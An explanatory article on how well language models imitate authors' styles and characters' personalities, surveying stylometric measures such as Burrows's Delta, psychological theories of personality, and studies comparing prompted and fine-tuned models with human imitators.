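# Whether language models can reproduce an author's or a character's voice, and why personality is hard to imitate

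## What a voice consists of and how imitation is tested

In literary imitation, a user asks a language model such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to write like a particular author or talk as a particular character. A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Its training text includes famous novels and much of what people have written about them, so a user can ask for a page in the style of Ernest Hemingway, or a conversation with Sherlock Holmes, and get something fluent within seconds. Researchers call a model that plays a part a role-playing language agent. *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the parts into types of people (a mathematician, an extrovert), well-known characters (Socrates, Hermione Granger) and private individuals, whose own messages and habits supply the data.

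A voice is everything in a text that makes it recognisable as one person's, from wording and rhythm to what the person notices, wants and would say. Imitating an author's voice differs from imitating a character's. Watson narrates most of the Holmes stories, so a model imitating Arthur Conan Doyle's writing in them usually has to produce Watson's narration, including its set-piece descriptions of visitors. A model playing Holmes has to answer questions in the first person, without Watson's narration to explain him.

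### Style, knowledge and personality

Style is the part of a voice that shows in the wording: vocabulary, sentence structure, punctuation, and how often common words appear. In Arthur Conan Doyle's *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes* (1892), Holmes says "Quite so" and "Pray take a seat", and he likes a balanced rebuke, such as when he tells Watson, "You see, but you do not observe."

A character's voice depends partly on knowledge, meaning what the character can and cannot know. Holmes recognises a swamp adder at sight and knows that seventeen steps lead up to his rooms, but when Watson first meets him he doesn't know that the earth goes round the sun. Such gaps matter as much as what the character knows, and a language model, trained on text about nearly everything, tends to fill them. Researchers call this character hallucination, and Chen and colleagues give the example of a Socrates who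 can write computer code.

A character's personality shows in his choices. When a masked king calls at Baker Street in great agitation, Holmes shuts his eyes, asks him to get on with it, and yawns. When Helen Stoner arrives shivering with fear, he offers her hot coffee, pats her arm, and notices the hidden finger marks on her wrist. Her violent stepfather, Dr Roylott, then bursts in shouting threats, and Holmes remarks that the crocuses promise well. A reader who knew only Watson's famous description of Holmes as a cold reasoning machine who finds all emotion abhorrent would expect the yawn but not the kindness to Stoner.

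Chen and colleagues class style and knowledge as the superficial aspects of a character, and personality and thinking as the deeper ones. *Test-Time-Matching* (Zhan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) separates what a character says, which personality and memory determine, from how the character says it, which is style. The role-playing system built on this division first writes a plain answer from the character's personality and background, then corrects it against facts retrieved from the source book, and finally rewrites it in the character's phrasing.

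The division is useful but imperfect. Zhan and colleagues warn that when a model removes the style from a sentence, it may also change the meaning, especially in archaic language such as Classical Chinese. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the traits perceived in a model's dialogue shifted when the assigned role or manner of expression changed, even though the personality instruction stayed the same. Some of what readers take for personality is therefore probably style.

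### Personality as a pattern of "if this, then that"

Psychologists had to account for how a person's behaviour varies between situations long before anyone tried to automate Holmes. For most of the twentieth century, they looked for traits that would hold across situations, so that the most conscientious student in the classroom would also be the most conscientious in the dormitory. The correlations were low, though not zero. Psychologists usually responded by averaging each person's behaviour over many situations and treating the variation as error.

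Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, argued that averaging a person's behaviour across situations discards much of what is distinctive about them. Their main evidence came from a six-week summer camp for children aged 7 to 13, where observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours. The observers recorded how children behaved in five situations, which were being teased or provoked by a peer, being approached by a friendly peer, and being praised, warned or punished by an adult. For a behaviour such as verbal aggression, the researchers measured how far each child was above or below the group's usual level in each situation, which gave the child a profile of five numbers. They then made a second profile from a separate set of occasions and correlated the two.

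If the ups and downs were noise, the correlation should average zero. It averaged 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly, helpful talk. Child 9 was far more aggressive than the others when an adult gave a warning, and less aggressive than most when a peer was friendly. Child 28 was most aggressive when a peer was friendly, and took warnings without much fuss. A single score for "aggressiveness" would not show when each child tended to be aggressive, which a camp counsellor needed to know.

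These correlations are moderate, and the one for helpful talk is weak, so the pattern is only a tendency. Mischel and Shoda found some support for it in adults when they re-examined observations of 63 college students. Students who thought of themselves as consistently conscientious were no more consistent across situations than the rest. But their if-then profiles had a stability of nearly 0.5, while the profiles of students who thought of themselves as inconsistent had almost none. People's sense of their own consistency may reflect the stability of this pattern.

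The theory also explains where the pattern comes from. People differ in their interpretations, expectations, feelings, goals and abilities, and a given situation activates only some of these. On this view, Holmes is rude to self-important visitors and kind to frightened ones because each brings out a different side of the same personality.

So no single sentence contains the personality. *Towards Human-Like Interaction* (2026), which applies this line of psychology to artificial agents, notes that social norms and the demands of a task can lead people with quite different traits to the same choice. Holmes says "Pray take a seat" to both the king and Roylott. Any Victorian host might have said it to the king out of ordinary politeness, but it is close to an insult when said to Roylott, who is furious and has just forced his way in. Because the words are identical, counting them would not distinguish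 the two uses.

The hard part for an imitator is working out what a character would do in a scene the author never wrote. In Doyle's four novels and 56 stories about Sherlock Holmes, nobody asks Holmes to look over a job application or to admit that he gave a wrong answer five minutes ago. Users of chat models often ask for such things. To decide how Holmes would respond, the imitator has to infer from the stories what he cares about, because a stock of his phrases will not settle it.

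*Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns Mischel and Shoda's theory into a procedure for models that stand in for participants in psychology experiments. The first request has the model summarize the person's dispositions, with no information about the experiment. The second has it infer the person's state of mind in the particular situation, and the third has it make the decision based on that state of mind alone. Across two families of classic studies and four models, this procedure matched the human results better overall than giving the model a profile and the question together. The comparison used group figures such as choice rates, so it is only indirect evidence about how well a model can play one particular person. Still, it suggests that a longer description is not the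 only way to improve a model's portrayal of someone.

### What human imitators copy

People have been imitating Holmes since the nineteenth century, and a 1980 bibliography listed over a thousand parodies and pastiches. Nyqvist (2017), in *Authorship and authenticity in Sherlock Holmes pastiches*, points out that most of these are not pastiches in the literary critic's sense of sustained imitation of a writer's style. They reuse the characters, the plot patterns and familiar details such as the Persian slipper full of tobacco, the Stradivarius and the hasty steps on the stairs, but pay little attention to Doyle's prose.

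Even imitators with good reason to be faithful rely on the original's plots. Adrian Conan Doyle, son of Arthur Conan Doyle, published *The Exploits of Sherlock Holmes* with John Dickson Carr in 1952. According to the preface, he worked at his father's desk and the stories had new plots. Yet his story "The Deptford Horror" repeats "The Speckled Band" almost stage by stage. In both, a guardian who wants a young woman's inheritance sends a poisonous animal through the ventilation, a snake in the original and a spider in the imitation.

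Nicholas Meyer's novel *The Seven-Per-Cent Solution* (1974) tries to imitate Doyle's prose. Nyqvist compares Meyer's introduction of Sigmund Freud with Doyle's introduction of Roylott and finds that both describe the man's posture, clothes and facial expression. But Meyer's sentences are simpler, his description doesn't end with the kind of animal comparison Doyle uses, and his Holmes talks a little like the hero of an action film. The narration in Michael Dibdin's *The Last Sherlock Holmes Story* (1978) reads very much like Doyle's, but Holmes turns out to be Jack the Ripper, so a writer can evidently keep an author's style while overturning the character.

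Ordinary imitators may still be able to copy an author's prose. Most Holmes writers may not have wanted to, and Nyqvist counts a significant number who imitate it closely. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) describes an experiment that also suggests ordinary imitators can do this. Brennan and Greenstadt had online workers read 2,500 words of Cormac McCarthy's *The Road* and then describe their own day in that style. Two of the programs that tried to identify the writers attributed the passages to McCarthy about half the time. Probably lay people can pick up a distinctive style in one sitting and the programs were also easy to fool. McCarthy's bare, grim prose is especially easy to imitate.

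### How a chat model comes to have a manner of its own

A chat model starts out as a base model, a network trained only to continue text. In training, the network repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word in books, web pages and encyclopedias, and a procedure adjusts its weights (its internal numbers) to make the actual next word more probable. A base model given the first page of a Holmes story will write a second page. If it is given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions, since some texts are lists of questions.

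Post-training turns this model into an assistant. Developers first train it on requests paired with good answers. In preference training, which comes next, raters compare alternative answers, a further model often learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the chat model towards answers that score well. Chen and colleagues credit this later training with the model's ability to follow an instruction such as "play Hermione Granger" at all, and they list more attractive and less harmful conversation among its aims. The training also leaves the model with a default character, the assistant persona, which is helpful and even-tempered. This persona might show through when the model plays a character such as Holmes, who is often neither, but whether it does is an empirical question.

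A user can get a model to imitate a voice by prompting it, which leaves its weights unchanged. The prompt may contain a profile describing the character, sample passages, or both. This needs no further training and works for a new character at once, but the material has to fit within the amount of text the model can take in. Zhan and colleagues noticed that models asked to summarize a character's traits tend towards generic and risk-averse descriptions, so a profile written by a model can leave out some of the personality.

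Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on one author's works or on dialogue from a set of characters. It requires suitable texts and computing power, and usually separate training for each new voice. Comparing prompting with fine-tuning helps to find the cause of a failure. If a model cannot write like an author when prompted but can after fine-tuning on that author's books, the network was already capable of the style, and the failure came from the prompt or from tendencies the model acquired in post-training.

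### Three kinds of test

The oldest tests come from stylometry, the statistical measurement of style, and they count words. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) recounts the field's best-known success, the 1963 work of Mosteller and Wallace. They used the frequencies of 70 function words, small words such as "of" and "upon", to decide whether James Madison or Alexander Hamilton had written twelve disputed *Federalist Papers*. Writers choose such words with little thought, so their habits are hard to disguise. Burrows's Delta, a common measure for literary texts, also uses the frequencies of very common words.

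Newer tests use a style embedding. A trained network assigns each text a list of numbers, often several hundred, so that texts by one author lie close together. Researchers commonly measure closeness by cosine distance, which compares the directions in which two lists point:

cosine distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

If the lists had only two numbers, a passage by Doyle might be (3, 4) and an imitation (4, 3). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each list has length 5, the square root of 9 + 16, so we divide 24 by 5 × 5 to get 0.96, and subtract that from 1 to get a distance of 0.04. A text at (−4, 3) would have a sum of zero with the Doyle passage, and so a distance of 1. Lists that point the same way have distance 0, and lists that point in opposite ways have distance 2. Two genuine passages by Doyle also lie some distance apart, so the imitation's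 distance has to be compared with theirs.

When word counts or embeddings fail to distinguish an imitation from the original, the imitation may be good or the measure may be too crude. *Chasing the Ghosts of Ibsen* (2015) recalls a study by Somers and Tweedie of Gilbert Adair's *Alice Through the Needle's Eye*, a modern sequel in the manner of Lewis Carroll. Some methods distinguished Adair from Carroll and others did not, and the researchers asked whether the failures were due to a perfect imitation or to faults in the methods. These measures also largely miss how a character behaves, so a Holmes who grovelled to the king would pass if his sentences matched Doyle's style perfectly.

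Human readers in a blind test can notice the grovelling. They read genuine and imitated passages without being told which is which, then say which one the author wrote, which is closer to a sample, or which they prefer. Preference doesn't measure resemblance, because a reader may well like the imitation better for being smoother than the original. Readers also need to know the author. Chen and colleagues note that people who know a character well are hard to recruit, and that such tests are expensive and hard to repeat. A reader given one short passage sees only one situation, which is too few to show a pattern on Mischel and Shoda's account.

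To test how well a model plays a character, researchers hold a conversation with it and score its character fidelity, which is how closely its words and actions match the character. The scoring guide in *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) has separate scales from 1 to 5 for knowledge, conduct and manner of speaking. A voice that is generic or sounds like an assistant gets the lowest mark for speech. One criterion in *EvolvingWorld* (2026) is whether the character would still be recognisable with the name hidden. Other researchers have the model answer a personality questionnaire in character, or choose what the character would do next from a fixed set of options. In *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026), Li, Wei and colleagues object that questionnaires are static, so they miss how a character behaves as a conversation develops, and that a model can recall every fact about a character and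 still not act like that character.

A second language model, called a model judge, now does much of this scoring. Model judges tend to overrate fluent replies that are out of character. A human marker using the same character profile can make a different mistake, because the profile is only somebody's summary. For example, a marker who relied on Watson's description of Holmes as a cold reasoning machine would mark the real Holmes down for ordering hot coffee for a shivering client.

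## Hemingway, Mary Shelley and other canonical authors imitated by prompt

Ernest Hemingway and Mary Shelley suit a test of imitation because both are famous and their prose is very different. In *Beyond the surface*, Mikros (2025) had GPT-4o (released by OpenAI in May 2024) write 45 short pieces of fiction and compared them with Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* and Shelley's *Frankenstein*.

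A story about sharks and a story about an Arctic voyage will contain different words whoever writes them, so Mikros chose nine themes that both novels share, including isolation, the consequences of ambition and mortality. Mikros found these by searching the novels for groups of words that tend to occur together. GPT-4o then wrote about each theme in response to five prompts. One gave only the theme and a length of 2,000 words, to sample the model's own style. Two made the same request but specified the style of Hemingway or Shelley. The other two included 15,000 words from the middle of one of the novels and told the model to study the passage's sentences, vocabulary, tone, pacing and dialogue before writing.

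Some simple averages give a first idea of the results:

| Text | Different words per 1,000 | Letters per word | Words per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Old Man and the Sea* | 346 | 3.84 | 14.2 |
| Imitation, Hemingway named | 478 | 4.49 | 13.5 |
| Imitation, Hemingway excerpt | 427 | 4.29 | 13.0 |
| *Frankenstein* | 443 | 4.42 | 41.5 |
| Imitation, Shelley named | 456 | 4.71 | 17.7 |
| Imitation, Shelley excerpt | 386 | 4.53 | 19.8 |
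| GPT-4o's own manner | 440 | 4.72 | 15.0 |

When the prompt named Hemingway, the model wrote short sentences, as his reputation would suggest. But its vocabulary became more varied than in its own style, when it should have become less varied, because Hemingway often repeats plain words. Prompting with the excerpt corrected only part of this. With Shelley, the excerpt made word length more accurate but vocabulary less accurate. Mikros concludes that GPT-4o captures sentence-level traits but struggles with the richness of an author's vocabulary. That conclusion fits the Hemingway figures better than the Shelley figures, since the sentences in the Shelley imitations are less than half as long as hers.

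### Burrows's Delta

Averages like these are a weak test, because very different writers can have the same average sentence length. Mikros's main comparison used the 1,000 most frequent words and a version of Delta, a measure that John Burrows published in 2002.

To compare two texts with Delta, a researcher starts with a larger collection and counts how often each of the commonest words appears in every text. Each frequency then becomes a z-score, which tells how unusual the text's use of that word is:

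z = (frequency in the text − average frequency in the collection) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the frequency typically varies from one text to another. A z-score of 2 means that the text exceeds the average by twice that amount. Delta is the average gap between the two texts' z-scores over all m words, ignoring whether each gap is positive or negative:

Δ(A, B) = (|z₁(A) − z₁(B)| + … + |zₘ(A) − zₘ(B)|) / m

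The table works this through for three words, with invented frequencies per 10,000 words:

| Word | Text A | Text B | Average | Standard deviation | z of A | z of B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 600 | 700 | 600 | 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| and | 500 | 350 | 350 | 75 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| upon | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The gaps add up to 4.5, and dividing by the number of words, three, gives a Delta of 1.5. Text B has 100 more uses of "the" than text A and only three more of "upon", yet "upon" counts for more, because three is a large difference for a word whose frequency usually varies by two. Without the z-scores, a few very common words would determine the result. A Delta of 1.5 means little on its own, so in an authorship dispute the researcher calculates Delta between the disputed text and each candidate's work. The candidate with the lowest value is the likely author.

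Mikros used Cosine Delta, which measures the cosine distance between the same two lists of z-scores. For (0, 2, −1) and (1, 0, 0.5) the distance is 1.2, so the two texts depart from the average in slightly opposite directions. This version is less sensitive to differences in text length, which helps when comparing a novel with a 2,000-word text. *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* (2026) notes that no version of Delta works best on every collection.

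The most common words are mostly function words, which are hard to disguise. According to *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026), they also occur everywhere and depend little on the topic. Someone imitating Hemingway can easily add a bullfight, but to match his rate of "and", they would have to join clauses with it as often as Hemingway does on every page, which would also change the rates of "but", "which" and "who". Names, by contrast, depend on the story. *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts of the Apostles?* (2026) points out that a character called Oliver produces a large difference in word frequency that has nothing to do with style.

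Evidence from a related task suggests that language models are no better than human forgers at imitating an author, even though they learn from the statistics of text. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), three models rewrote people's personal narratives, and the largest changes were in function words and vocabulary. All three models also made the narratives more like one another.

### Close to the right author, but not close enough

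In Mikros's comparison of common words, the imitations of Hemingway grouped together and so did the imitations of Shelley, so the model wrote differently for each author. Neither group matched the author's own writing, though imitations prompted with an excerpt came somewhat closer than those prompted with only a name.

Mikros then cut all the texts into 500-word passages and trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into labelled groups, to tell seven "authors" apart. These were the two novelists, GPT-4o in its own manner, and the four sets of imitations. The classifier was right 80 to 84% of the time, depending on which features it used, and it rarely misclassified the novelists' own passages. It was least accurate on the Hemingway imitations written from an excerpt, which overlapped with both Hemingway's own writing and the other imitations.

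Mikros takes this as a sign that Hemingway's plain style is easier for the model than Shelley's. The evidence is mixed, because the Shelley imitations came closer to their original than the Hemingway ones did when compared on common words. With only one book per author, the classifier may also have learned to recognise the Hemingway book's subject, an old man in a boat, rather than his style.

An imitation can resemble the right author more than any other and still be easy to distinguish from that author's own writing. In *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French*, Icard and colleagues (2026) tested the resemblance with three French novelists. Marcel Proust wrote long, intricate sentences, Louis-Ferdinand Céline used a slangy spoken French, and Marguerite Yourcenar wrote balanced prose full of historical names. Three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5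 Flash) rewrote 96 accounts of the same Paris bus journey in the style of each novelist. A classifier trained only on genuine passages then assigned each of the 864 rewrites to one of the three novelists.

Using short strings of letters, the classifier matched 97% of the genuine passages held back for testing to their authors, and 66% of the imitations to the intended author. Guessing would give 33%. With function words alone, the figures fell to 83% and 53%, so here too the common words were the weaker part of the imitation.

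The results behind the 53% average differ greatly between authors. On function words, the classifier attributed 85% of GPT-4o's Yourcenar imitations to Yourcenar but only 26% of its Proust imitations to Proust, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4o's ordinary literary French may be closer to Yourcenar's than to Proust's, in which case little of the 85% is due to imitation. Mistral Large did much better with Proust, at 60%.

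Even the 66% overstates how close the imitations came, because the classifier had to pick one of three novelists. It labelled a text as Proust whenever his style was the nearest of the three, however distant. Mikros's classifier could also label a text as an imitation, which made the genuine passages easy to separate.

A language model's default style, which it has to escape to imitate an author, is quite uniform. O'Sullivan (2025), in *Stylometric comparisons of human versus AI-generated creative writing*, applied Delta to the 100 most common words in 250 stories by online workers and 130 by GPT-3.5 (2022), GPT-4 (2023) and Llama 3 70b (2024). Neither the workers nor the models were asked to write in a particular author's style. Each story continued one of two premises in which a human creates an artificial human and somebody falls in love with it. Each model's stories formed a tight cluster,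 tighter for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5, and the human stories were much more spread out.

Some of this contrast comes from the study's design, because stories by many people are bound to vary more than stories by a single writer, and each model is in effect a single writer. It would be fairer to compare the model's stories with several dozen by one person. But the clusters still matter for imitation, since Mikros found that even the pieces written from an excerpt overlapped considerably with GPT-4o's own style.

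### What gives the imitations away

In *Decoding AI Authorship*, Alsadhan (2026) looked for features that separate imitations from originals, using the poems of Walt Whitman and William Wordsworth and the tweets of Donald Trump and Barack Obama. Between December 2024 and March 2025, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote 300 poems per poet and 3,000 tweets per politician. The prompts were one-line requests without sample passages. A classifier built on BERT, an older and smaller language model, distinguished real texts from imitations with 90 to 97% accuracy, and was least accurate on GPT-4o's imitations of Wordsworth.

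A second classifier used only eight numbers per text and was right 84 to 96% of the time, better than a version that used the whole vocabulary. Three of the numbers measured readability and contributed little, so the models evidently roughly matched the difficulty of the original writing. The most useful number was often perplexity, which measures how badly a language model, here GPT-2, predicts each next word, so conventional phrasing scores low. Obama's tweets had a median perplexity of 64, while the medians for the imitations were between 18 and 28.

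Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the median perplexity of both Whitman and Wordsworth almost exactly, yet its poems were the easiest to detect, at about 97%. Repetition may be part of the reason. Alsadhan's totals imply that Whitman's 300 poems contain about 7,400 different words, while Claude's 300 Whitman imitations, almost as long in total, contain about 3,300. A single imitation could have an unusual vocabulary, but Claude must have repeated the same unusual words in poem after poem, which a reader who saw only one poem could not notice.

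The remaining four numbers came from the program LIWC, which counts words from psychological categories and turns the counts into scores from 0 to 100. One is emotional tone, where higher means more positive. Obama's real tweets had a median of 20, and the imitations had medians of 78 to 97. Trump's real tweets also had a median of 20, but GPT-4o's imitation scored 76 and Gemini's scored 3. The identical medians for such different politicians suggest that many short tweets contained no emotional words and received the same neutral score, so the tweet figures are rough.

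Alsadhan describes a consistent bias towards positivity and attributes it to preference training. The imitations were more positive than the originals in nine of the twelve pairings of author and model, but Gemini's imitations of Trump and Whitman were more negative. Alsadhan did not test base models, so the experiment cannot show whether preference training caused the bias.

Another LIWC score measures how personal and self-revealing a text is. Wordsworth's poems had a median of 26, and the three models' imitations scored between 78 and 91. The models may have been imitating the popular idea of a Romantic poet, who constantly writes about his own feelings, rather than Wordsworth, who also wrote at length about shepherds and beggars. These scores reflect personality more directly than the frequency of "the" does, but a word count can give only a rough idea of it.

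A model may also pick up an author's reputation from other people's imitations. WashU's *ChatGPT struggles to imitate famous authors* describes a project that Gabi Kirilloff and Claudia Carroll began in 2024. They had a GPT model imitate ten nineteenth-century authors, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain. Their best classifier used 207 features and separated real texts from imitations with 99% accuracy, but imitations of Twain were far more likely than the others to pass as genuine.

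Kirilloff and Carroll suggest that the internet is full of fan fiction, reviews and modern retellings of Austen and Dickens, while most of the online text associated with Twain is his own. On this theory, more text about an author can make the imitation worse. They had not yet tested the theory, and other explanations are possible. If it is right, Sherlock Holmes should be hard for a model to imitate, since so many people have imitated him.

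### A human imitator as a control

Most of these experiments lack a skilled human imitator, so they cannot show how much of the failure is peculiar to models. Romanian literature has such an imitator in Radu Albala, a professional writer and one of the closest followers of Mateiu Caragiale's style. Caragiale died in 1936 without finishing his novel *Sub pecetea tainei* (*Under the Seal of Secrecy*). In the 1970s a rumour went round literary circles that somebody had found the ending, and for a short time the text passed as possibly genuine. Albala then revealed that he had written it and had meant to fool the experts.

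In *Analyzing Large Language Models' pastiche ability*, Dinu, Florescu and Dinu (2025) asked six models from 2024 (ChatGPT-4o, Claude Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen 2.5 72b, Llama 3.1 70b and WizardLM-2 8x22b) for continuations about as long as Albala's. Each prompt included the unfinished novel and told the model that it was Caragiale. On a measure of how closely two texts match in their use of function words, Albala's continuation scored 0.66 against the original, and the models' continuations scored between 0.47 and 0.63. Albala's also shared more words and phrases with the original than any model's did.

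With one text per model, the gap between 0.63 and 0.66 is too small to mean much. Most of the classifiers attributed Albala's continuation to Albala rather than Caragiale, including one that gave Albala a probability of 57% and Caragiale 28%. So an imitation that had deceived human experts still contained Albala's own habits. A classifier's ability to detect a model's imitation of Hemingway is therefore poor evidence that readers would reject it.

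Dinu and colleagues also read the continuations closely and found faults that matter more to a reader. Caragiale used many archaic word forms and quoted French, Latin and German. The models used words that suited the period but gave them modern spellings, and most left out the foreign phrases. Caragiale's novel alternates between two first-person narrators, and Albala kept the alternation. Four of the models used only one point of view, while ChatGPT and Claude kept both but switched between them at the wrong moments.

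Most of the models also gave the mysterious story a happy ending. The exception was Gemini, which killed the main female character. It was also the only model whose safety settings the researchers had switched off, and they suspect that the filters explain the happy endings. One story from one model cannot establish that, but the endings still show a difference that word counts would miss.

### Recognising a style and producing it

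In *Looking for the inner music*, Hicke and Mimno (2025) tested whether models could recognise an author from a single sentence of 20 to 50 words, taken from novels published between 1839 and 1937. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3 8b (2024) and Flan-T5 XL (2022), to name which of 27 authors wrote each sentence. Both models were right more than half the time, compared with less than 4% for random guessing, and both did better than Cosine Delta.

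On novels left out of the fine-tuning completely, accuracy fell to about one sentence in four. That is still far above guessing, but the drop means that some of what the models had learned was about particular books. The same could easily have happened to Mikros's classifier, which had only one book by each novelist.

Hicke and Mimno then altered the sentences to find out what the models relied on. Shuffling the words greatly reduced accuracy, and Flan-T5 XL did worse than a simple method that ignores word order. Hiding the function words also reduced accuracy, but hiding the same number of words at random reduced it at least as much. An author's style therefore includes the order of words and the choice of less common ones, both of which Delta ignores. A model could use "and" as often as Hemingway did and still put it in places where he never would.

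Without any fine-tuning, Llama 3 named the author of 33% of the sentences. It correctly attributed about 88% of those by Dickens but only about 1% of those by Marie Corelli, who is much less famous. Hicke and Mimno think the model had memorised many of the famous texts. A model that has memorised a sentence from *Bleak House* can attribute it to Dickens without having learned anything general about how he writes.

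The strongest recent result comes from *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026). The study gave Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's model of late 2026, 15,000 anonymous peer reviews written for a machine-learning conference in 2020. The model named the reviewer correctly 55% of the time, with no list of candidates and no access to the web. Memorised sentences cannot explain this, because neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. The model must have generalised from other things the same people had written, although it may have recognised their opinions and favourite topics as much as their style.

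Recognition depends heavily on the model's familiarity with the writer. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5, another 2026 model, identified the author of 92% of stories by writers it rated as very familiar, 20% of stories by writers it rated as moderately familiar, and none of 91 stories by unknown writers. They also found that having an AI rewrite a text only partly hides who wrote it. This fits the idea that a voice includes what a person notices and chooses to say, as well as how they word it.

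Hemingway and Mary Shelley are among the most familiar writers, so if a 2026 model failed to imitate them, it probably wouldn't be because it didn't know their work. A model may be able to recognise a style without being able to write in it, just as many people can recognise a friend's handwriting but couldn't forge it. One characteristic phrase may be enough to identify an author, but an imitation has to be right in sentence after sentence, and a slight excess of one common word becomes measurable over a whole story.

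All the imitations in these experiments came from models from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may well do better. The nearest evidence from 2026 is about models writing in their own style. Desai and colleagues collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models, and Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of the texts that came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Current models therefore still have a recognisable style, but the experiment did not test whether it remains recognisable when they are asked to write like Hemingway.

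The imitations were also first drafts. None of these researchers had a model revise its draft after comparing it with the original, though a model that can identify an author from one page might be able to find where its own imitation goes wrong.

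## Fifty prize-winning authors: prompted and fine-tuned models against trained writers

Radu Albala's continuation of Caragiale's novel was a single imitation by an exceptional imitator. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) is a much larger study that compares models with people. The people were 28 Master of Fine Arts (MFA) students from leading American creative-writing programmes such as the Iowa Writers' Workshop. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024. Both groups imitated 50 authors, including Ernest Hemingway, Virginia Woolf, Han Kang and Junot Díaz. Thirty-four of the 50 have won at least one major prize.

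Each task began with a real passage by the author, which neither the human writers nor the models saw. Both received the same prompt, which contained a detailed description of the passage's content, 20 other excerpts from the author's work, and notes on the author's style by doctoral students in English literature. For Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie, the passage was a dinner party scene in which Ifemelu, emboldened by white wine, tells liberal guests what it is like to date a white person. The style notes mentioned Adichie's Igbo phrases, her irony and her strong female characters. Each imitation could be up to 450 words long. The human writers earned $75 per excerpt and had no time limit.

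Three people imitated each author, and the researchers paired each of the 150 human excerpts with a model's excerpt on the same content. Readers judged the pairs without knowing where either excerpt came from. To judge quality, they saw only the two excerpts. To judge likeness, which the researchers call stylistic fidelity, they also saw the original passage and chose the excerpt closer to it in voice and style.

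The judges were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 general readers with college degrees. Three of the writers and about twenty general readers judged each pair and gave reasons for their choices. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, so they had less room to pick a convenient analysis after seeing the results.

### Training a model on one author's books

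The researchers then repeated the contest with fine-tuned models for 30 of the authors, all living. They used only GPT-4o, the only one of the three models that customers could fine-tune this way at the time. They bought the authors' e-books and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o wrote a plain description of what happens in each passage. For each author, the researchers then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o to produce the author's passages from the descriptions.

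One of the paper's examples is the opening of Annie Ernaux's *Shame*, which begins "My father tried to kill my mother one Sunday in June". The description of the passage includes Mass, the lunch, the quarrel and the struggle in the cellar, but leaves out the cakes from the baker and the comedy programme on the radio. A model learning to turn such descriptions back into Ernaux's prose has to supply details like these, so the training covers some of what she notices as well as how she words it.

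The researchers trained each fine-tuned model on an author's books, leaving out the original passages used in the contest. Each model wrote one excerpt, which competed against the three human excerpts for that author. If an excerpt copied phrases from the original or missed part of the content, they generated another. They also had the ordinary GPT-4o correct the excerpts' grammar and any awkward or illogical sentences. They mention no such editing of the human excerpts, so the contest may have slightly favoured the fine-tuned models.

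### Which excerpts readers preferred

The table gives the share of pairs that each model won against the human writers.

| Model | Likeness, MFA readers | Quality, MFA readers | Likeness, general readers | Quality, general readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 38% | 43% | 54% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 32% | 19% | 53% | 62% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 17% | 19% | 45% | 50% |
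| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 74% | 58% | 80% | 70% |

When the models were only prompted, the MFA-trained readers clearly preferred the human writers, although Claude came fairly close on quality. The general readers were evenly divided on likeness and somewhat preferred the models on quality. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the model on both measures, and the change was larger for likeness.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report these results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. For the MFA-trained readers, the odds ratio for likeness was 0.16 with prompting and 8.16 with fine-tuning. For quality, the ratios were 0.13 and 1.87, respectively. The ratio of 8.16 means that the model won about three in four pairs, not eight for every one it lost.

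The difference arises because the analysis enters each judgement twice, once for each excerpt. The MFA-trained readers chose the fine-tuned model's excerpt for likeness 200 times and the human one 70 times. The odds of choosing the model were therefore 200/70, or 2.86, and the odds of choosing the human were 70/200, or 0.35. Dividing the first by the second gives 8.16, which is the square of the ordinary odds. If p is the share of pairs that the model won, then

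odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

By the same conversion, the 1.87 for quality means a share of 58%. The experts' "six- to eight-fold" preference for people over prompted models comes to about two and a half wins for each loss.

In the study's first version, 131 general readers preferred the fine-tuned model about as strongly as the experts did. After the study grew to 516 general readers, they preferred it by a clearly wider margin. They also agreed with one another about individual pairs much less than the experts did, so their judgments are better evidence of what an average reader prefers than of the quality of any particular excerpt.

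### Clichés and remorse

Fine-tuning made the excerpts much harder to detect. Pangram, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones (one out of 30). It flagged none of the human excerpts. A second detector, GPTZero, flagged 91% of the prompted excerpts and none of the fine-tuned ones.

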